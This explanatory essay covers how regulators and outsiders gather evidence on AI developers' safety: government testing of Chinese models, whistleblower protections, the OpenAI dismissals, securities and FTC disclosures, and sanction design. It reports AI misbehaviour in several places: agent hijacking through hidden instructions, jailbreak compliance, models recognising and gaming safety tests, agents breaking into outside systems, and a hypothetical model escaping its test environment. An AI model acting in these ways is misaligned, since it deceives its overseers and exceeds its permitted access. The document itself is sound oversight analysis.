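The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. They used the developer's recommended settings and first reproduced two of its published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. They sent no questions to Z.ai's servers, so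 the company could not see the tests or substitute a different model.

The staff then gave the model tasks with a fixed budget. In PortBench, a test that CAISI keeps private, the model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden checks test whether the new version works. ExploitBench, a public test, covers 41 flaws in software from Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the flawed version of the software and the patch that fixed it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can.

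A closed model is harder to test. The tester has to reach it through the company's servers, like any customer, and the company can watch the questions, change the model or close the account. Many companies also add filters that block dangerous requests, so a poor score may reflect the filters rather than the model's ability. CAISI tested American models with those filters switched off, but a silent company is unlikely to offer that, so an outside test shows only the minimum its model can do.

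Outside testing can be limited even when a model's weights are about to be released. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, a few days before its weights were due out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's hosting limited them to a few cyber tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which made it less precise than their estimates for other models.

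### CAISI's results on Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025 and has continued with the leading new releases.

| Published | Model tested | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | A modest improvement |
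| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025 |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Other open-weight models | The most capable of them at cyber tasks |

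For its estimate of eight months, CAISI (2026) used a method from school examinations. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

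The gap between the two models varied widely from test to test, which a single number doesn't show. They were within three points of each other on one set of mathematics problems, but on PortBench GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek's model 44%. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about level with American models released two months earlier. Once a model is public, outsiders can make this kind of correction even if its developer is silent or selective about results.

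NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey an attacker's instructions hidden in the material they were reading (agent hijacking). CAISI also tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which did better. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it, and it refused most overtly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused when testers simply asked it to build attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks. Z.ai had published no results of its own on cyber abilities, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's tests provided information the company had not disclosed.

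In early December 2026, the newest model assessment that NIST listed from CAISI, by then abbreviated CAISSI, was one of GLM-5.3 published on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so a second opinion is useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on 30 October, which found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This finding supports Anthropic's view of the model's abilities, but not its figures on safeguards.

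CAISI also has a stake in the results, since it is part of a government competing with China. When the first evaluation came out, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI's figures seem fairer than his announcement. For V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing the results, and it found the model cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

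Political control over publication is a bigger problem. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports. Senator Budd asked the White House in a letter to let the research appear (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). CAISI has since published three assessments, all of Chinese models. If an institute needs a minister's permission to publish, its work is useful to the government but may not inform anyone else.

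### What a test leaves out

A test covers only the tasks its designers chose. The cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. An ordinary coding test would have missed this because its prompts wouldn't have mentioned those subjects. Models from any country can differ in behaviour in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, a point the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) makes about Chinese models.

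Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A test that finds no deception is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds some.

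Outsiders can learn very little from tests about how a company trained its model. The files of an open-weight model show how many parameters it has but not how much data it was trained on, and the rule of thumb for training compute requires both numbers. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that Moonshot used advanced chips in Thailand and trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. No score on ExploitBench could confirm either claim. Tests also can't show whether a developer guards its weights well or has had an accident. And if a company keeps its best model for internal use, outsiders can't test that model at all.

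### People inside the company

Employees can fill some of these gaps. They may know that a training run passed a legal threshold or that a manager dropped a test. California's SB 53 protects some of them. It bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and can make it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate.

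In a dispute over retaliation, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who files one, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter.

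The main protections do not depend on revenue, so they would apply inside a laboratory with no product once it trained a large enough model. But they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the data centre and sees an alarming log probably doesn't qualify, and neither does a contractor. General employment law still protects people who report a suspected breach of law to the government, but many worrying events in an AI laboratory break no law.

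The EU's AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can write to it anonymously through an encrypted website, in any official EU language, and the office can send follow-up questions without learning who they are. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. It is less clear how much the directive would help someone dismissed by an American company in San Francisco.

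Insiders' reports vary in quality. An engineer who watched a model get out of its test environment is a good witness to that event, but may know only by rumour how much compute the company used. Insiders may also have a grievance, which is a reason to check their claims against records, not to ignore them. In a secretive company with a small safety team, even an anonymous report may identify its author, because only a few people knew the facts.

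### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how vulnerable staff can be when they deal with outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to press reports, some of that information allegedly went to an outside safety organisation.

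The three researchers then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) covers both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

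On 9 October OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what information was involved, so outsiders can't decide between the two accounts. Both could be partly right. A researcher may break a rule about documents while doing work the company asked for, and a company may enforce such a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

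METR is a private nonprofit, so it is not among the recipients that SB 53 lists. An employee has a strong claim to protection when reporting a serious danger to the attorney general but a weak one when reporting it to METR, even if the company invited METR in and METR understands the problem much better. The researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) likewise treats the episode as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

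A company needs rules on what staff may tell evaluators, because employees can't each decide which secrets to hand over and an evaluator's computers may be easier to break into than the company's. But an evaluator who hears only from staff whom managers have briefed will miss a lot. An audit agreement could solve most of the problem by naming the subjects that staff may discuss freely, giving them a secure way to pass on documents, and forbidding punishment for honest answers on those subjects. It could also require someone outside management to review the evidence of any alleged breach before the company dismisses anyone. Legislators could make a small change to SB 53 by adding accredited auditors to its list of protected recipients.

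### Securities filings

An AI company that shares nothing with safety researchers may still have to disclose a good deal to investors. Before it first sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement called an S-1, which contains audited accounts, the main risks to the business, significant legal disputes, and details of directors and large shareholders. The S-1 is more credible than a blog post on safety because buyers of the shares can sue over a material false statement or omission, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake.

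Securities filings can contain facts about safety. In its amended S-1, for example, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. But Anthropic based this statement on progress it expected, which makes it harder to check. An investor could test a claim about observed progress against the company's records, but a claim about expectations is false only if the company did not hold them. The filing is strong evidence that Anthropic considered the threshold met, and much weaker evidence of how fast its research was going.

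The accounts can also show whether a law applies. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million at which the American state laws impose their heavier duties. If its revenue kept doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it would pass that threshold in 2028.

A company that raises money privately need not file an S-1. It may file only a Form D, a short notice that names its executives and directors and states how much it has raised. The form has a field for revenue range, but the highest option is "over $100,000,000" and the company may decline to answer. Even fuller filings such as the S-1 cover what matters to investors, so they might omit an incident in which a model got out of its test environment but harmed nobody.

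Documents are most useful when there are two to compare. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, based a complaint against OpenAI on the company's own safety documents. It would have had much less evidence against a developer that had published none.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents that a company would not choose to publish. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an inquiry that began that summer. The FTC reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force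 it to change how it designs its models. The European Commission has reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain models.

Investigators can use testimony to learn what documents omit, such as by asking an executive who decided to continue a test after a warning. Lying under oath is a crime. A company can challenge a demand as too broad, but if it ignores one, the FTC can ask a court to enforce it.

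The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which works better against some companies than others. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Investigators can compare a company's public promises with its internal records, but they have little to compare if the company has made no promises. An unfair practice need not involve a promise, but it must cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A laboratory with no customers would largely escape both tests.

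Both companies known to have received subpoenas had disclosed that their agents got into outside systems. Those disclosures may have made them easier targets than a competitor that kept quiet. If the FTC wants companies to keep reporting incidents, it should send some demands to developers that have disclosed nothing. The FTC normally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, so the public may learn little before a settlement or a lawsuit.

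### A case file on a silent developer

Suppose Orrin, an imaginary Californian developer, sells a closed coding model to businesses. It has published only basic facts about the model, such as its release date and supported languages. Officials suspect that Orrin breached SB 53 in two ways, by operating as a large frontier developer without the required safety framework and by hiding a critical incident in August. They have collected eight pieces of evidence.

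| Evidence | Reliability | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Orrin's website contains no safety framework | High: anyone can check | A breach, if Orrin is a large frontier developer |
| A government institute, using a customer account, finds that the model can carry out most of a simulated cyberattack | High for behaviour, and a minimum for ability | The model is capable; nothing definite about compute or revenue |
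| A permit shows a 70-megawatt data centre | High for capacity, low for use | Orrin could have passed the compute threshold |
| A Form D shows that Orrin raised $3 billion but declined to state its revenue | High for the money raised | Orrin could afford a very large training run |
| A newspaper, citing one unnamed investor, puts last year's revenue at $600 million | Fairly low | Orrin passed the revenue threshold |
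| A safety engineer tells the attorney general that she saw a model enter an outside server, and has heard that training passed 10^26 FLOP | Moderate for what she saw, low for what she heard | An incident occurred; weak support on compute |
| An anonymous post describes the same incident | Very low: the engineer may have written it | Almost nothing new |
| Orrin ignored two letters from officials | Very low: it had no duty to reply | Almost nothing |

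If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the 70 megawatts in the permit can run 50,000 chips. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40% use, training on them would reach the legal compute threshold in about 58 days. Orrin may have used the chips to serve customers instead, but given its equipment, competitive model and $3 billion, an official might reasonably put the chance that it passed the threshold at 85%.

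The evidence is weakest on revenue. If the single investor's figure leaves the official 50% sure that Orrin passed the revenue threshold, the chance that it passed both thresholds is about 43%, assuming the two are independent. They probably aren't, since companies that train large models tend to earn more. But the chance of both cannot exceed the 50% for revenue alone, however closely the two are related. That falls short of "more likely than not", the usual standard in a civil case, so the evidence does not support a finding that Orrin breached its duty to publish a framework.

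It does justify an inspection, because the chance of a breach is substantial and checking would place little burden on Orrin. The company would only need to produce its accounts, to settle the question about revenue, and records of its largest training run, to settle the one about compute. SB 53 creates no inspectors, so the attorney general would have to use the office's general power to subpoena documents.

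The August incident needs more investigation before anyone alleges a breach. Even if the engineer is right, California's definition covers an escape without injury only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The attorney general should first ask the owner of the outside server for its logs, which Orrin doesn't control. If they match the engineer's account, the subpoena should also cover Orrin's records of every security incident between June and October, since Orrin might work out who reported the August incident if the subpoena covered only that one.

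None of the eight items is evidence of how well Orrin protects its model's weights, so they do not justify an inspection or a finding on that subject. If Orrin refuses to produce the accounts and training records, the attorney general can seek a court order for them without first proving that Orrin broke SB 53.

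## Choosing sanctions and applying them

Even if the attorney general proves that a developer such as Orrin broke SB 53, the penalty may be too small to matter to the company. Economists usually judge this with a condition from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will obey a rule when

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that a regulator detects and proves a breach, F is the penalty, and G is the company's gain from the breach.

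Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping tests that its safety framework promises. A large company could plausibly gain that much. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that tighter security for evaluating and training its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Releasing a model even a few days early could be worth $50 million to a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, which takes in that much about every 22 hours.

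If a company with $20 billion in turnover gains $50 million from a breach, a $1 million fine can't deter it even if detection is certain, because the company would still be $49 million ahead. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, which would deter the breach if the chance of detection exceeded 50 ÷ 600, or about 8%.

### How secrecy raises the penalty

Rearranging the condition gives F > G ÷ p, so the penalty has to rise as detection becomes less likely.

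| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh a $50 million gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million |
| 50% | $100 million |
| 20% | $250 million |
| 8.3% | $600 million |
| 5% | $1 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion |

If a company hides its records well enough to cut the chance of detection from 20% to 5%, the penalty must be four times as large to deter it equally well, and even $600 million is no longer enough. Regulators can't keep raising fines to compensate, because a court may find $5 billion out of proportion to skipped tests, and nobody can collect more than the company has. Audits and whistleblower protection, which raise the chance of detection, will often be a better investment.

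The actual fine may be well below the legal maximum. If the developer expects to pay $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, the chance of detection has to exceed 83% to deter the breach. A very small fine fails to deter even if the regulator stops the breach early. If the $50 million gain accrues evenly over a year and the regulator ends the breach after three months, the developer keeps $12.5 million and pays a $1 million fine.

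The formula leaves out bad publicity, lawsuits and managers' own sense of obligation, so a modest fine may work better than it predicts, though it may also work worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now saw the extra time as something they could buy. Companies may not behave like parents, but a developer could similarly budget $1 million a year for fines and ignore its framework.

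### What the laws allow

Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) lists four breaches for which the state can fine a large frontier developer: failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation. New York punishes the same four breaches but allows fines of up to $3 million for each violation after the first, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Illinois set the same amounts as New York, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

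*Article 101* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The breach must be intentional or negligent.

US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by early October.

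| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Needed to reach $50 million | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 50 violations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 18 violations | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 18 violations | In force from January 2027; audits from 2028 |
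| EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | One breach, if turnover is about $1.7 billion or more | Commission can fine since August 2026 |
| Schatz and Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | One violation lasting 200 days | Proposal |

New York's maximums were originally much higher, at $10 million and $30 million according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. At those levels, three violations would have been enough. Fisher Phillips, another law firm, calls the reduced penalties "still substantial", which is true for most businesses but hardly for a frontier developer.

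The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations, because California's penalty clause does not define the term. A developer that left four risk assessments out of each of three reports might have committed three violations or 12. Even for 12, the penalty would be at most $12 million.

A daily penalty avoids some of this difficulty, and it grows while the company delays. It works well for a missing document, because the company can stop the penalty by producing the document. It works less well for a hidden breach unless the days count from the breach rather than from its discovery. Another of Warner's bills uses daily fines. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as at least $100,000 a day for as long as an unregistered frontier model stays available.

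Fines based on turnover can be small for a company that spends heavily but sells little. When turnover is below €500 million, 3% of it is less than €15 million, so the fixed amount applies. A laboratory that spends billions on training but has no sales would therefore face a fine of at most €15 million, if the AI Act covered it at all. For Z.ai, which sells its models, the same fine would be about a seventh of its 2025 revenue. Legislators could close this gap by basing the maximum on the company's turnover or its spending on compute, whichever is larger.

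In the three states, only the attorney general can seek these fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes one partial exception in California, where covered employees can sue over retaliation. A victim or a watchdog group can complain to the attorney general but can't bring the case, so p also depends on whether one elected official wants to pursue it. In the EU, a company that builds on another developer's model can lodge a complaint with the Commission, which decides whether to act.

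### Penalising a refusal to give evidence

Suppose the developer with $20 billion in turnover has broken the rule and a regulator asks for its test records. The regulator has a 50% chance of proving the breach if the company hands over the records, but only a 5% chance if it refuses. With a $600 million fine, refusing cuts the expected penalty from $300 million to $30 million. A guilty company would therefore be better off refusing unless the refusal itself cost it more than $270 million.

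Refusal should therefore be an offence in itself. A fine is easy to apply because the regulator always knows when a question goes unanswered. With the chance of detection close to 100%, a penalty slightly above $270 million would be enough. False answers are harder to deter. If the regulator discovered only one in four, the penalty would have to be about $1.1 billion, which is a reason to check answers against evidence that the company doesn't control.

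Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request for information or documents, supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or denying the Commission access to a model. The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's main rules. Other EU laws are more lenient towards obstruction. The regulation on foreign subsidies, for instance, caps such fines at 1% of turnover. The Commission is pursuing a case of this kind against the shopping platform Temu. Its preliminary view is that Temu's operator failed to supply documents during an unannounced inspection in Ireland, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026).

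The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for AI Act cases, lets the Commission demand access to a provider's model weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. Such logging is a problem for voluntary auditors when they work on a developer's own equipment. Outside experts who run evaluations for the Commission must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with a provider in the previous 12 months.

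California's law has no comparable provision. Refusing to answer the attorney general is not one of the law's four breaches, so if Orrin ignored a subpoena for its accounts, the state would have to get a court order and then ask the court to punish Orrin if it disobeyed. This takes time, and a company may gain enough from the delay to cover its legal bill.

An offence of refusing to give a regulator information needs limits. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents from a company but couldn't force it to admit a breach. An AI regulator can reasonably follow the same rule by requiring a company to hand over a training log but not to admit wrongdoing.

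Regulators can also penalize silence without a fine. If the Commission asks a company to identify and justify its secrets and the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the documents as not confidential. Similarly, when a developer refuses to say how much compute it used, a regulator with other good evidence could presume that the model meets the threshold for coverage until the developer shows otherwise.

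### From a correction order to exclusion

Regulators can start with the mildest sanction before resorting to a fine. This is an order to correct the fault, for example by publishing a missing risk assessment. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to comply with its duties, and to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A correction order places little burden on an honest company, but it gives a dishonest one no reason to comply before it is caught.

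The next sanction is publicity. From 2009, the American workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Matthew Johnson (2020) compared cases just above and just below that amount, and estimated that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. The effect may be smaller in AI, where companies are few and already receive heavy press coverage. It should also be weaker for a developer that sells to consumers who care mainly about price.

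The next step is a fine, and after that a government can refuse to buy from the company. Losing public contracts would hurt a developer that sells to agencies or hospitals, but not one without government customers. Governments can also misuse this sanction. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. A company can't reasonably treat the loss of a contract as a penalty for poor safety practice unless the government publishes its grounds beforehand.

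Restricting a model is far more severe than a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a model brings in a quarter of a developer's $20 billion annual turnover, suspending it for a week would cost the developer about $96 million in sales, more than 90 times California's maximum fine. Customers would suffer too, so a narrower order, such as switching off the model's ability to act on outside systems, is often better. A recall would achieve little if the model is open-weight and people have already downloaded it.

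Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach. This may be the most useful power in the procedure, because an ordinary case can outlast the model it concerns.

The last step is to exclude the company from a market altogether, a question that arises mainly with foreign services. Exclusion ends the danger from the company's products in that market, but also most of the regulator's contact with the company and leverage over it. It has no effect on a laboratory with nothing to sell, for which the equivalent sanction would be an order to stop training or give up its rented chips. The state penalty clauses provide only for fines, and the EU's power of restriction covers the availability of models on the market.

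### Helping and punishing

Scholars of treaties have disagreed for decades about how far compliance depends on sanctions. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually intend to keep their treaties. When states fail to do so, the cause is often ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or the time that large changes take. Sanctions do little about such causes, and states rarely impose them. Chayes and Chayes preferred what they called management: clearer rules, open reporting, technical help and talks about problems.

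Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote their 1996 paper largely in reply, arguing for stronger penalties in deep agreements. The two sides disagree mainly about whether those who break a rule are unable to follow it or choose not to.

The cause of an AI company's secrecy suggests which approach a regulator should try. A developer that never ran a required test because it has only three safety staff needs a template, advice and a few months. A large fine might use up money the company needs to fix the problem. A company with a real trade secret needs a secure way to hand it over, and punishing it makes sense only if it still refuses. If another country's law forbids disclosure, neither advice nor a fine will remove the conflict, and the two governments will probably have to negotiate.

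A company that is unwilling to comply should be punished. If it avoids questions because the answers could embarrass it or help people sue it, it already understands the rule and has the staff to follow it, so more guidance would mainly give it more time.

Early experience in the EU gives the enforcement side some support. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that in March 2026, five months before the Commission could impose fines, an official said some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information. The larger providers were slow even with the summary of training data, which was already mandatory. If lack of capacity were the main cause, the smaller companies would probably be further behind. But large companies also have more secrets and more lawsuits to worry about, so their hesitation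 doesn't prove bad faith.

Regulators usually can't tell at first why a company is silent. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, recommends starting with persuasion and imposing harsher sanctions only if the company keeps resisting. A company that needed help will use it, while one that ignores repeated offers gives the regulator some evidence about its motives. The approach fails if the regulator never moves beyond persuasion, so every offer of help should come with a deadline and a named next step. If a company's conduct is reckless or the danger is immediate, the regulator should go straight to the harsher measures.

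### The allegations against OpenAI

Cases that have tested these powers so far, or the powers in neighbouring EU laws, have reached very different stages.

| Company and law | What has happened | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SB 53 | The Midas Project alleged breaches in February and September 2026 | Allegation, which OpenAI disputes |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, EU AI Act | The Commission asked for information and is reportedly planning investigations | No finding |
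| Temu, EU regulation on foreign subsidies | The Commission set out its objections in July 2026 | Preliminary view |
| X, EU Digital Services Act, over its Grok tool | The Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 | Formal investigation |
| X, EU Digital Services Act, over transparency | The Commission fined X in December 2025 | Finding, which X appealed |

The Midas Project's first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its older safety document, required extra safeguards for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the framework's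 wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Fortune, 2026).

The September complaint is easier to test. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It lists risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that the company promised to assess every new model in each category, assign it a tier from one to three and apply the matching safeguards.

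The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that a company is free to choose its own rules but must then follow them.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It did test these models under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. OpenAI calls that framework its foundation for managing severe risks, and says the newer document applies relevant parts of it to particular legal requirements. But the framework contains no assessment of loss of control, according to the Midas Project, and OpenAI's agents made that danger prominent over the summer.

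Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but only OpenAI knows whether it assigned them privately. A court might also have to decide whether the company promised to publish them. If OpenAI assigned the tiers and promised only to use them internally, much of the complaint would fail. The attorney general could find out whether OpenAI assigned them by asking for the dated records of each assignment. The complaint seems strong enough to justify that request, since OpenAI has explained in its answer how its two documents relate but not where the assessment of loss of control is.

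Neither complaint is a finding, and only the attorney general could take either one to court. Fines for three proven violations would total at most $3 million, which the developer in the earlier example takes in about every 80 minutes. A public judgment that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more than the fines.

### The Commission's requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and began by sending companies letters requesting information. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission announced the letters on 1 September, which some reports mistakenly give as the date they were sent. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies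 using new AI powers* (2026) adds that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

The best evidence on what the AI Office asked is a speech that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave in Dublin on 14 October. She said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the speech and cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly judged these insufficient.

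The Commission has since confirmed those two names. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. By 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation or found either company in breach.

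The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an incident Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models gained access to three outside organisations. Both happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act extends that far. The Commission would have a simpler case if either company had given incomplete or misleading answers, because it could fine the company for those answers without settling what the research exemption covers.

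Judging the answers will be hard for a small office. Agence Europe reports that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, little more than one per company that received a letter. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission.

The Office must also decide what counts as a bad answer. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office enforces against criteria that the companies largely set themselves. In its tests of what Astra could do, for example, OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming that the model was able to help but unwilling. This is a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a safer-looking score. Martino Lena wants the Office to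 publish a list of where developers make such judgements, so that each company has to explain its own. The list would also make fines easier to defend, since a company could hardly claim not to know what it had to explain.

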